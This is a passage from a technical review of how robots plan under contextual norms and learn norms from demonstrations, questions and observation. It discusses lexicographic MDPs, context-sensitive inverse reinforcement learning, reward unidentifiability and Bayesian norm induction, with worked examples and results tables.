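In the worst case, the computation needed for the repair grows with $|C|^2|S|^2|A|$, which is manageable for the warehouse's three contexts. But if each context is a combination of yes-or-no facts, the number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of facts, as does the number of states in the Normative MDP.

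### Inferring which context applies

Sometimes nobody has labelled the states with their contexts. Rustagi and colleagues then infer $\mathcal Z$ from an expert's demonstrations, $\tau$, on the assumption that everything else in the model is known, including the ranking and rewards for each context. For a state $s$ with a list of observed rewards $\vec r$, one for each objective, the probability of context $c$ is

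$$\Pr(c\mid s,\vec r,\tau)\;\propto\;\sum_a \Pr(\vec r\mid s,a,c)\,\Pr(a\mid s,c,\tau)\,\Pr(c\mid\tau)$$

The first factor is 1 if the rewards match those of context $c$, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the expert took action $a$ and the policy for $c$ recommends it, and 0 otherwise. The last is the prior probability, which reflects how often $c$ appears among the contexts that would explain what the expert did. The planner assigns the state to the most probable context and breaks ties by choosing the one highest in $\Omega$.

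For example, suppose the expert turns away from a short corridor. If only the policy for the worker zone would take that turn, the state belongs to the worker zone. If all three policies would go straight on and the rewards do not distinguish them, the demonstration does not help identify the zone, and the state probably ends up in the caution zone by default.

Because the second factor is all or nothing, a single wrong turn at a place the expert passes only once can rule out the true context. In states that no expert visited, the planner uses its own computed policies in place of the expert's actions and starts by treating all contexts as equally likely. It can then distinguish the contexts only by the observed rewards.

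### Results in simulation and on a robot

Rustagi and colleagues tested the method on the warehouse and on two other simulated problems. In one, an underwater robot collects chemical samples while protecting coral and avoiding currents that drain its battery. In the other, a partly self-driving taxi balances a quick journey against a smooth one and against staying on roads where it can drive itself. Each problem had five versions, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Every cell gives the percentage of conflicts, followed by the percentage of trials in which the agent reached its goal:

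| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older lexicographic planner, one context after another | 40.4 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 |
| Neural network with adjustable weights on the objectives | 28.7 / 62.4 | 11.2 / 94.1 | 4.2 / 98.6 |
| Merged policy without repair | 19.8 / 88.4 | 34.2 / 83 | 6.7 / 95.2 |
| Merged policy with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
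| With repair and inferred contexts | 0 / 97.2 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 62.8 |

When the contexts were known, the repair removed every conflict. Without the repair, the warehouse robot failed on about one trip in six, so loops are common enough to matter, at least in these problems.

The inferred contexts came from ten demonstrations per version by a simulated expert that knew the whole model. They worked well in two of the problems, but in the taxi problem the agent reached its goal in only 62.8% of trials, with a spread of about 36 percentage points. This was far worse than the result for a merged policy with the correct contexts and no repair. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the poor result to states assigned to the wrong context. The check did not catch these failures because it requires only a nonzero chance of reaching the goal.

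The researchers also compared the methods by their worst score on any objective, and their own method scored highest when the contexts were known. This measure favours balance, but a lexicographic agent is supposed to sacrifice a lower objective for the slightest gain on a higher one. A good worst score therefore does not show that the agent followed its ranking.

In a physical version of the warehouse, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot collected and delivered an object. Over five trials with the repaired policy, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for keeping out of the workers' way. With inferred contexts, the scores were 0.88 and 0.99. Without the repair, the robot never reached its goal and scored 0 on both. Five trials are too few to show which of the two successful versions is better, but the failure without the repair matches the simulation results.

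In all these tests the contexts were fixed to places or to other parts of the state. The planner's advance check depends on this because it requires knowing which policy the robot will follow in every state. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) leaves to future work contexts that change over time, contexts that the agent can only partly observe, and robots in different contexts that get in each other's way. The modular method copes more easily with a changing context because the robot looks up the active norms at every step, but the robot discovers a loop only after entering it.

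### Who sets the priorities?

In the Normative MDP, a self-interested agent weighs each penalty by the chance of having to pay it. Nobody has to rank the norms, because the ranking depends on the authority's fines and how well it enforces them. For example, if the fine for invading privacy is 10 and the agent has to pay it one time in five, the agent counts it as 2. If the fine for parking illegally is 3 and certain, the agent would rather invade somebody's privacy than park illegally.

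The authority's reasons for enforcing a norm may have little to do with the norm's importance. In Fagundes and colleagues' simulation of one-way lanes, the authority earned money from fines and spent money on monitoring. With ten agents on the lanes, its profit was highest when it detected only 3% of violations. They warn that the norms might not keep the traffic in order if enforcement is this lax.

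The numbered priorities of the Modular Normative MDP do not depend on enforcement, but the designer has to choose them. They are also rigid, since a norm overrides any number of lower-ranked norms that conflict with it, even if most people would think the lower-ranked ones matter more together.

Krishnamoorthy argues that the right order depends on the environment, even for two instances of the same norm. In one simulated kitchen, a fire starts on the stove just as a child walks in, and the robot has to decide whether to put out the fire or move the child first. The answer presumably depends on the size of the fire and the child's distance from it, so no fixed number can express it. The same research group has run experiments on how people rank norms in the home.

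Giving each context its own ranking partly answers this objection, but a strict order is easy to get wrong. In an example from Rustagi and colleagues, a car in a construction zone puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, pedestrian safety second and speed third. Taken literally, this ranking requires the car to accept any amount of danger to a pedestrian in return for slightly smoother ground. Whoever writes such a ranking probably means only that rough ground matters more than usual in construction zones, and a larger penalty for driving on it would express that better.

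The ranking of contexts has the same weakness as fixed priorities, because $\Omega$ is a single order that applies everywhere. In the warehouse, the caution zone outranks the worker zone, so on slippery tiles in a corridor full of workers, the robot protects itself from slipping first and considers the workers last. When the planner repairs a loop, it also changes the worker zone's policy first. The designer could add a context for slippery corridors with workers, but every such overlap needs another context and another decision. The number of possible rankings also grows quickly, from 6 for three objectives to more than 3.6 million for ten.

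Designers can reasonably fix some priorities in advance. For example, traffic law already lets an ambulance ignore a speed limit, and a robot can adopt that rule unchanged. For less familiar combinations of norms, Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking often rests on the subjective judgement of domain experts and has serious ethical implications. Their inference method does not help anyone choose a ranking, because it takes the rankings as given and learns where each one applies.

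## How can norms and their contexts be learned from demonstrations?

Most of the methods above require a designer to specify every norm, the size of its sanction and the conditions that activate it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers rewards from demonstrations, could spare the designer some of this work. Guo and colleagues adapted IRL to norms whose activation depends on context. Their method, Context-Sensitive Norm IRL, learns a reward function for each norm and the activation function that scores the norms. It does not learn the other parts of a norm, such as its modality or the authority behind it.

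### From demonstrations to probabilities

A demonstration is a sequence of states, contexts and actions:

$$(s_1,c_1,a_1),\;(s_2,c_2,a_2),\;\dots,\;(s_T,c_T,a_T)$$

For the delivery robot, one entry might be (fork, occupied, take the hall). The learner sees the context at every step, but nobody tells it which norms were active or how bad it would have been to break them.

The designer still chooses the number of norms and a list of state features $f(s)$, such as whether the agent is standing next to a particular guest. Each reward function is a weighted sum of these features, $R_k(s)=\theta_k\cdot f(s)$, so learning a norm's reward function means finding the weights $\theta_k$. The activation function $\phi_a(s,c)$ is a small neural network with weights $\alpha$.

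A softmax choice rule connects these quantities to the expert's behaviour. Let $Q_k$ be the optimal Q-values for $R_k$. The learner averages them using the activation scores, and assumes that the expert prefers actions with a high average:

$$\bar Q(s,a|c)=\sum_k\phi_a(s,c)_k\,Q_k(s,a),\qquad p(a|s,c)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar Q(s,a|c)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\bar Q(s,a'|c)}}$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. At $\beta=0$ the expert chooses at random, and at a high $\beta$ it almost never makes a mistake. Because every action has a nonzero probability, one odd move does not rule out an otherwise good explanation.

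Suppose the bathroom is occupied and $\beta=1$. The bathroom route is worth −2 under the task reward and −12 under the norm's reward function, while the hall is worth −5 under both. If the network gives the norm a score of $w$ and the task $1-w$, the bathroom route is worth $-2-10w$ on average.

| Norm's score $w$ | Bathroom | Hall | Probability that the expert takes the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 | −5 | 12% |
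| 0.5 | −7 | −5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | −11 | −5 | 99.8% |

If an expert always takes the hall when the room is occupied, a high score is more plausible. The learner looks for the $\theta$ and $\alpha$ that make the whole set of demonstrations most probable.

### The two gradients

The learner improves its guesses in small steps, and a gradient gives the direction of each step. For the reward weights of norm $k$, the gradient at one entry of a demonstration is

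$$\nabla_{\theta_k}\log p(a|s,c)=\beta\,\phi_a(s,c)_k\Big[\nabla_{\theta_k}Q_k(s,a)-\sum_{a'}p(a'|s,c)\,\nabla_{\theta_k}Q_k(s,a')\Big]$$

The bracket compares the expert's action with the average of the actions the model expected. The learner changes $\theta_k$ to raise the value of the expert's action relative to that average. Because the activation score multiplies the bracket, a demonstration changes a norm's reward only to the extent that the norm was active at the time.

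At the fork, for example, the learner might adjust the size of the sanction. A larger sanction makes the bathroom a worse choice but doesn't affect the hall. So whenever the expert avoids an occupied bathroom, the learner increases the sanction by an amount proportional to $w$ times the probability the model had given to the bathroom. Once the model gives the hall a probability close to 1, further demonstrations of the same kind change the sanction very little.

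A Q-value includes later rewards, so the learner also has to know how $\theta_k$ affects those. It finds out by repeating an equation that resembles the Bellman equation:

$$\nabla_{\theta_k}Q_k(s,a)=f(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|s')\,\nabla_{\theta_k}Q_k(s',a')$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy for norm $k$ alone. The result is a discounted count of the features the agent will meet if it follows that policy.

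The second gradient adjusts the activation network:

$$\nabla_\alpha\log p(a|s,c)=\beta\sum_k\Big[Q_k(s,a)-\sum_{a'}p(a'|s,c)\,Q_k(s,a')\Big]\nabla_\alpha\phi_a(s,c)_k$$

The bracketed term is the advantage of the expert's action, meaning how much better that action is than the model's average action under reward function $k$. In each context, the network learns to give higher scores to the reward functions under which the expert's action makes sense. With $w=0.1$ and an occupied bathroom, taking the hall is 6.2 points better than average under the norm's reward and 2.6 points worse under the task's, so the norm's score rises. When the bathroom is free and the expert walks through it, the signs reverse and the norm's score falls.

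### A cocktail party and a marathon

Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. The first was the cocktail party on the 15-by-15 grid, where the agent's job is to reach the kitchen. Guests start to want something at random moments. The expert serves the nearest guest who wants something and heads for the kitchen when nobody does. The activation network receives each guest's status and distance from the agent. The researchers generated 500 demonstrations of up to 40 steps each.

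In the second simulation, a supply car follows a marathon runner along three lanes, each 40 units long. The runner is faster than the car. At some supply points a tired runner rests for four time steps, and the car should get there before the rest is over. At the others the runner passes through without resting, and the car should stay away. A program that chose its actions by the softmax rule with $\beta=15$ again generated 500 demonstrations.

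In both settings the agent ended up behaving much like the expert. At the party it first learned to approach guests, including those who wanted nothing, and later learned to leave those guests alone. The supply car eventually helped the runner as often as the expert did. Its rate of interruptions started at zero because an untrained car does not get near the runner. The rate then rose, and took a few hundred rounds of training to fall to a fairly low level.

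Guo and colleagues compared their method, Context-Sensitive Norm IRL, with Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy IRL and maximum likelihood IRL. With a single guest or supply point, all four methods learned to help every time. They also learned to leave the guest alone, although maximum entropy IRL was worse at this. In the marathon, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood IRL did not learn to stay away from a runner who needed nothing, while Context-Sensitive Norm IRL never interrupted.

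Those two methods became too slow with more guests or supply points, so only Bayesian IRL was compared with the new method at five guests or supply points. At the party, both learned the task from 200 demonstrations and Bayesian IRL was faster at the sizes tested, so the party alone gives little reason to prefer the new method. The marathon gives a better reason, because the new method learned to help and interrupted fairly rarely. With the same 500 demonstrations, Bayesian IRL helped less often, and its interruption rate stayed flat because it never caught up with the runner. The new method still did better when both had only 100 demonstrations.

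The evidence is limited, though. Guo and colleagues present most of their results as curves, without final figures or margins of error. In the marathon, the simulated expert chose its actions by the same rule that the learner assumed, which people might not do. The designers had also picked features that marked each guest or supply point, with one reward function for each, so the learner did not have to discover what the norms were about.

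### Averaging rewards and averaging values

The model's definition also differs from the way it learns. By definition, the agent follows the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the reward functions, $\sum_k\phi_a(s,c)_kR_k$. The two gradients are for a different rule, which first finds the optimal Q-values for each reward function and then takes their weighted sum. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and the analysis that follows is not theirs.

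Suppose a waiter robot can serve a drink to only one of two guests, Ana and Ben, whose reward functions have equal weight. It can go straight to either guest and earn 1 on that guest's reward function. Or it can walk to the middle of the room and choose a guest there, but by then the drink is a little warm and the robot earns only 0.9. There is no discounting.

| Action | $Q$ for Ana's reward | $Q$ for Ben's reward | Average of the Q-values | Best average reward it can get |
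|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the middle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The averaged Q-values favour the middle by a wide margin, although it is the worst of the three options. This happens because Ana's Q-value assumes that the robot will go on to serve Ana, while Ben's assumes that it will go on to serve Ben, and the robot cannot do both.

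*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same mistake in agents that combine advice from several learners. Adding up separately optimised Q-values replaces the maximum of a sum with a sum of maxima, which is never smaller, so the agent overrates actions that postpone a disagreement between learners. It may even postpone the disagreement forever. If two goals are worth the same and the discount factor is above 0.5, an agent that can stand still will do so, because both goals will still seem within reach at the next step. According to Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each learner can avoid the problem by using Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the value of the actions the whole agent actually takes.

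The mistake can also distort what the learner infers from an expert. If the expert gives Ana's reward a weight $w$ between 0.5 and 1, going to Ana is worth $w$ and going to the middle is worth at most $0.9w$, so the expert goes straight to Ana. But the averaged Q-value of the middle is 0.9 whatever the weight. The learner can explain the expert's choice only with a weight above 0.9, so it would conclude that the expert hardly cares about Ben.

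None of this matters when one score is close to 1, because the agent then has only one set of Q-values to follow. That may be why the agent did well at the party, where the expert always attended to one guest at a time. It could matter for a robot that has to balance privacy against noise.

Using the definition as written would take a lot of computation, because every new set of scores would give a new reward function and the agent would have to solve an MDP for each. The method needs little computation because it averages Q-values instead. An earlier poster by some of the same researchers, *Developing Ethical Agents via Context-Sensitive Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues), suggests that they had this in mind. It shows the activation scores feeding into a "norm-modified value map". The researchers say they chose the design because there are usually far fewer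 norms than contexts, and because people mostly act on what they perceive without predicting the next context.

### One mapping from contexts to rewards

Guo and colleagues' learner keeps a separate reward function for each norm. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in contextual MDPs*, do without norms and learn a direct mapping from the context to the reward. Their contexts stay fixed for a whole episode, like the age and weight of a patient. In the simplest version, the context is a list of $d$ numbers, there are $k$ state features, and a table $W$ records how much each feature matters in each part of the context:

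$$R_c(s)=c^{\top}W f(s)$$

The learner has to find $W$. For a given guess it works out the best policy in each context and compares this with the expert's behaviour. The comparison uses feature expectations, $\mu$, which are the discounted counts of features that a policy can expect to collect. The loss is

$$L(W)=\mathbb E_c\big[c^{\top}W(\mu_c^{W}-\mu_c^{E})\big]$$

where $\mu_c^W$ belongs to the learner's policy and $\mu_c^E$ to the expert's. It is the extra reward that the learner would earn compared with the expert if $W$ were correct. It is never negative, and when it is zero the expert's behaviour is optimal under the learned rewards. To reduce it, the learner lowers the weight of features that it visits more than the expert does and raises the weight of those that it visits less.

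The loss is convex in $W$, so the learner cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. After $T$ demonstrations, each from a new context, the excess loss is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(dk)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}$$

for the most efficient of their algorithms. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations, while extra features cost very little. One demonstration per context is enough, apart from a small error if the recording stops early. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the transition function and that the mapping really is linear.

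Once it has $W$, the agent can compute the reward in a context that nobody demonstrated and plan for it. If there is no time to plan, it can reuse policies from earlier contexts. When the context does not affect the dynamics, the reward it loses is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j\lVert c-c_j\rVert_\infty$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards and the last factor is the distance to the nearest familiar context. This helps with patients of similar ages. It is no use for the bathroom if the designer encodes "free" as (1, 0) and "occupied" as (0, 1). These are a distance of 1 apart, and at that distance the bound equals the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

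One of their simulations resembles a problem about norms. A car drives along a three-lane highway, and the context determines how much weight it should give to speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. For instance, an ambulance may leave the road to save time, but a bus should not. After training on demonstrations in some contexts, the learner drove almost as well as the expert in new ones.

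Belogolovsky and colleagues' main experiment used 14,591 hospital treatment records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records were divided into four-hour steps. The context was seven facts about the patient, including age, weight and any readmission. The state came from changing measurements such as blood pressure, which the researchers sorted into 5,000 clusters. The action was one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers trained on 60% of the records, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and counted how often each method chose the clinician's dose in the remaining 20%.

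| Method | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Contextual IRL with a neural network | 83.7% |
| Contextual IRL with a linear mapping | 45.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward | 73.1% |

The linear mapping, for which the guarantees hold, did much worse than behavioural cloning, which simply copies the clinicians. The neural network did best but has no such guarantee. Belogolovsky and colleagues take its success as a sign that physicians do adapt treatment to the patient. The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Behavioural cloning also received the context, so the comparison does not show how much the context helped. The neural network that did best was also far larger, with layers of up to 20,000 units against 625. Finally, agreement with clinicians does not show that patients would do better.

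### Does the learner need a hidden context?

In both methods, the learner observes the context. When demonstrators differ in ways that nobody recorded, the learner can try to infer a hidden, or latent, context for each one from their behaviour. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Does Latent Context Help?*, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagons about 7 kilometres wide and recorded each voyage as a series of moves between neighbouring hexagons. The learner received data on the ice, wind and waves, the position of the goal and nine facts about the ship.

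The study compared three models on 41 ships that were absent from training. The first used the same linear reward for all ships, and the second used a shared non-linear reward. The third had the same non-linear design plus a latent context of eight numbers for each ship, which it inferred from three of the ship's voyages.

| Reward model | Typical probability given to the ship's real move | New agent trained on the reward reaches its goal |
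|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Non-linear, shared | 23.7% | 59.1% |
| Non-linear, with latent context | 19.8% | 59.2% |

(The probabilities are conversions of the average log-likelihoods that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues report, with every ship counting equally.)

The middle row shows that the gain came from the non-linear reward, and that adding latent context lowered the likelihood by 16.5%. Comparing only the first and last rows would have made latent context look useful. Changing the latent context did alter the reward considerably, but the learner had mostly used it to store nine facts about the ship that were already in the state. In a test planned in advance, the researchers hid those facts, and the model without latent context still did better.

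Ships behaved differently from one another mainly because they sailed different routes. Once Vaidheeswaran and colleagues accounted for the route, most of the variation between ships disappeared. Context could also explain why people seem to follow different norms. If one delivery worker uses the bathroom shortcut more often than another, the first may be less considerate, or may work in the mornings, when the bathroom is usually free.

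However, the study does not show that hidden preferences are rare. When the researchers created artificial ships with two different steering habits, the latent-context model did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, so it might also have missed real differences between captains. The actions also did not include speed, which varied most from ship to ship.

The linear reward was the worst at predicting single moves but produced the most realistic complete routes. Routes from the two non-linear rewards were 12 to 14 times too long. However, a new agent trained on the linear reward learned to linger in places with high rewards and often did not reach its goal. A norm's reward function could fit every demonstration and still fail in the same way when a robot optimises it.

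### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If an expert takes the hall whenever the bathroom is occupied and the shortcut through it whenever it is free, a sanction of 4 explains this behaviour as well as a sanction of 400. But in a building where the shortcut saves 20 steps, a robot that learned 4 will walk in on people, while one that learned 400 will not. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that IRL is expected to carry over to new surroundings because it assumes that the expert's own reward function would produce the desired behaviour there too. However, the learner may have found a different reward function that fits the same demonstrations.

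*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for the ambiguity. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. And, as at the fork, the same behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards. More data of the same kind will not always help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. A recent robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still calls the problem inherently ill-posed.

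Both main methods have this problem. In contextual IRL, an all-zero table $W$ has zero loss, so Belogolovsky and colleagues rescale $W$ after every step to avoid that solution. In the marathon, the expert had $\beta=15$ but the learner assumed $\beta=5$, so the learned rewards would have to be three times the original ones to produce the same choices.

The softmax rule does extract some information from the expert's mistakes. If the expert takes the hall on 99% of the trips when the bathroom is occupied, and the norm's score is 1, then $\beta=1$ implies a sanction of about 7.6. The same behaviour implies a sanction of 5.3 with $\beta=2$, so the estimate depends on a value of $\beta$ that somebody has to choose.

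Context-Sensitive Norm IRL adds an ambiguity of its own. The averaged value of the bathroom route is $-2-Pw$, where $P$ is the sanction and $w$ is the activation score. A sanction of 10 with a score of 1 gives the same value, $-12$, as a sanction of 20 with a score of 0.5. From this behaviour, the learner cannot tell a mild norm that is fully in force from a serious one that is only half active.

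Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same result in the intended use, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Otherwise the learner needs more varied demonstrations. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees experts act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Their result applies to experts who choose actions with softmax randomness. At the fork, varying the length of the detour would help. If an expert who makes no mistakes avoids the occupied bathroom when the shortcut saves 3 steps but walks in when it saves 12, the sanction must lie between 3 and 12.

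### Experts who break norms

Guo and colleagues assume that the experts comply with the norms. When real people don't, the learner will underestimate the norm's strength. If people walk in on an occupied bathroom one time in five, a learner with $\beta=1$ and a norm score of 1 infers a sanction of only about 4.4. If they do it only when they are late, and the context doesn't include lateness, the learner averages over hurried and unhurried trips. If the context does include lateness, the learner may decide that being late is a legitimate exception, because a violation that everybody commits looks the same in the demonstrations as an exception that everybody accepts.

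Flawed demonstrations can still be useful if somebody knows how flawed they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) turns each demonstrator's declared level of imperfection into a limit on the possible rewards, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the limits. At the fork, a perfect expert who takes the hall shows that the sanction $P$ is at least 3. Suppose a second person always walks in, and we know this loses them at most 4 points. The loss is $P-3$, so the sanction is at most 7. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) likewise finds that adding imperfect experts can greatly reduce the set of rewards that fit. But to say how many points a person loses by breaking a norm, we must already know something about how serious the norm is, so the approach is more natural for clumsy driving than for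 rudeness.

### Situations that nobody demonstrated

In his review, Alcaraz criticizes most methods for learning norms because they do not properly separate a norm from the context in which it applies. He also reports the criticism that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is not enough on its own, because social norms change and depend on context. Context-Sensitive Norm IRL separates the two by using reward functions for the norms and a network for their activation. However, the network can only learn to distinguish contexts that appear in the demonstrations.

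Suppose on one trip in a thousand, the person in the bathroom has fallen and is calling for help. A set of 500 demonstrations has a 61% chance of containing no such trip. The learner would then have no evidence that this context differs from any other occupied bathroom, and would probably infer that the robot should stay out. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances produce over a million contexts, and 500 demonstrations of 40 steps can cover at most 2% of them.

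Guo and colleagues argue that their method avoids this difficulty because it considers only the part of the context that is relevant to the active norms. But the network has to learn which part is relevant from the same demonstrations alone. Kim and colleagues' guarantee for learning without a near-optimal demonstrator also depends on the data covering enough of the possible situations.

A learner may learn little even from a common situation. An expert who takes the hall because it is shorter reveals nothing about privacy, and an expert who never goes near a door might be obeying a rule or just have no business there. A learner could get more from seeing somebody told off. According to *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether artificial agents can pick up invented norms, compliant behaviour only narrows down the possible norms, while sanctions are direct evidence of what a community forbids.

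## How can an agent learn the norms of an unfamiliar setting?

A delivery robot starting work in a new building can see whether the bathroom is occupied, but not whether the people there mind being walked in on. It could infer this with inverse reinforcement learning if it had enough demonstrations of its own job, but nobody in the new building has recorded any. It has to learn from people's answers to its questions, their behaviour, and their reactions when somebody does something wrong.

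People can tell the robot a norm outright, but only if it knows what to ask. The robot can easily observe how people behave, but they do many things out of habit or convenience rather than because a norm requires it. When somebody sanctions an act, the robot can tell that they object to it, but may not be able to tell what about the act they object to.

### Asking

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a humanoid robot called Pepper learn norms by asking about them. They drove it through ten rooms at Penn State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each room, Pepper filmed its surroundings and guessed what kind of room it was in or that the kind was new to it. It guessed correctly in eight rooms. A person then typed in the correct answer, and Pepper asked up to three yes/no questions about what it was allowed to do there.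 It chose which actions to ask about at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching (filming through its camera) and walking.

The robot stores each norm in the form

$$\mathbb D_C^{[\alpha,\beta]}A$$

Here $C$ is a single context, such as "library", not the context space. $A$ is an action, and $\mathbb D$ marks it as obligatory, forbidden or permissible, though Pepper asked only about permission. The interval comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty with two numbers. The lower number, $\alpha$, measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number, $\beta$, measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. A first answer of "yes" gives [1, 1] and a first "no" gives [0, 0]. Pepper was told in the first library that it could not talk quietly and in the second that it could, so the interval became [0, 0.5].

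By the end, Pepper had learned something about 24 of the 30 combinations of room and action. For example, it learned that it was allowed to talk loudly only in kitchens, and to film in a kitchen but not in a bathroom. Some results are odd, such as the interval of [0, 0.5] for being quiet in a classroom. At least one answer must have been that Pepper was not allowed to be quiet there. The person may have been thinking of students who ought to speak up, but could not convey that with a yes/no answer.

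The intervals also have two weaknesses. Pepper is completely certain after one answer, even though its second visit sometimes contradicted the first. The order of the answers apparently matters too. Some intervals are [0, 0.5] and others are [0.5, 1], but with at most six questions per kind of room, each can only come from one "yes" and one "no".

The main difficulty for the delivery robot is that Pepper's contexts are too coarse. Pepper has one set of norms for bathrooms, whether or not anyone is inside. Adding occupancy would double the number of combinations to 60. To ask fewer questions, a robot could ask only when the answer might change what it does next. For instance, it would have no reason to ask about the bathroom if the hall were the shorter route anyway.

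Ayub and Wagner left the problem of acting on the norms to future work. The experimenter answered the questions, drawing on earlier studies of norms, so Pepper was not tested with people who were busy or unsure, or who disagreed with their colleagues.

### Watching

A newcomer can also infer norms by watching what people do, without being taught. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) models this with a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, in which the next state depends on what all of them do. In the norm-augmented version, each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but mostly comply with a shared set of norms, which it may not know.

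A norm $\nu$ is a rule that classifies an agent's history $h$, with $\nu(h)=0$ for compliance and $\nu(h)=1$ for a violation. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible norm and updates it as it watches. It also has a cost $\kappa(\nu)$ for violating a norm, which makes it want to comply even if nobody would punish it. Its reward becomes

$$R'(h,s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-\sum_\nu P(\nu|h)\,\kappa(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

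A norm that the agent considers 10% likely therefore carries a tenth of its full penalty. Calculating this for every possible set of norms would take too long, so in the experiments the agent either obeys the norms whose probability is above a threshold or draws a random set to obey for a while.

The possible norms are explicit rules. A prohibition consists of an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps. Because the trigger is part of the obligation, the agent learns when the obligation applies as well as what it requires.

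After seeing another agent take action $a$, the learner updates each norm separately:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\;\propto\;\pi(a|h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu),\qquad \pi(a|h,s,\nu)\;\propto\;e^{Q^\nu(s,a)}$$

$Q^\nu$ contains the values that the other agent would calculate if $\nu$ were the only norm. The second formula is the softmax rule from the previous section with $\beta=1$.

Suppose the delivery robot watches people at the fork while the bathroom is occupied. It does not know whether the building has a norm against going in, and assigns a 5% probability that it does, the prior that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used. People value the two routes as the robot does. The bathroom route is worth −2 without the norm and −12 with it, and the hall is worth −5 either way.

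| What a person does | Probability without the norm | Probability with the norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the hall | 4.7% | 99.9% | 21.1 |
| Walks in | 95.3% | 0.09% | 0.001 |

The robot multiplies the odds of the norm by the ratio in the last column. The odds start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. When one person takes the hall, the odds rise to 1.11, which is a probability of 53%. After a second person does the same, the probability is 96%, above the 95% threshold at which the learner in the paper starts to comply.

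The first person's choice is evidence mainly because the hall is longer than the bathroom route. If the two routes were equally long, about half of all people would take the hall without any norm, so the choice would have raised the probability only to 9.5%.

A single violation can undo this. If a third person walks in, the robot's belief in the norm drops from 96% to 2%. The robot assumes that everyone knows the norm and dislikes breaking it as much as losing 10 points, so it treats a violation as almost impossible if the norm exists. Its model leaves out other explanations, such as the person being in a hurry or answering a call for help. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used a smaller penalty of 1, equal to the reward for eating an apple. With that penalty, suppose an agent can only take a neighbour's apple or leave it, and nothing else affects the choice. If it leaves the apple, an observer's belief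 in a norm against taking it rises from 5% to about 9%. If it takes the apple, that belief falls to 3.5%.

### What the watcher learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world of apple orchards, private land and a river. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms about harvesting, property, cleaning and payment. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, considered 68 possible norms, and learned most of the five. The researchers say trial-and-error methods would need millions of steps.

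It also learned many norms that did not exist. The table shows recall (the proportion of real norms that the newcomer accepted) and precision (the proportion of accepted norms that were real).

| Part of the run completed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

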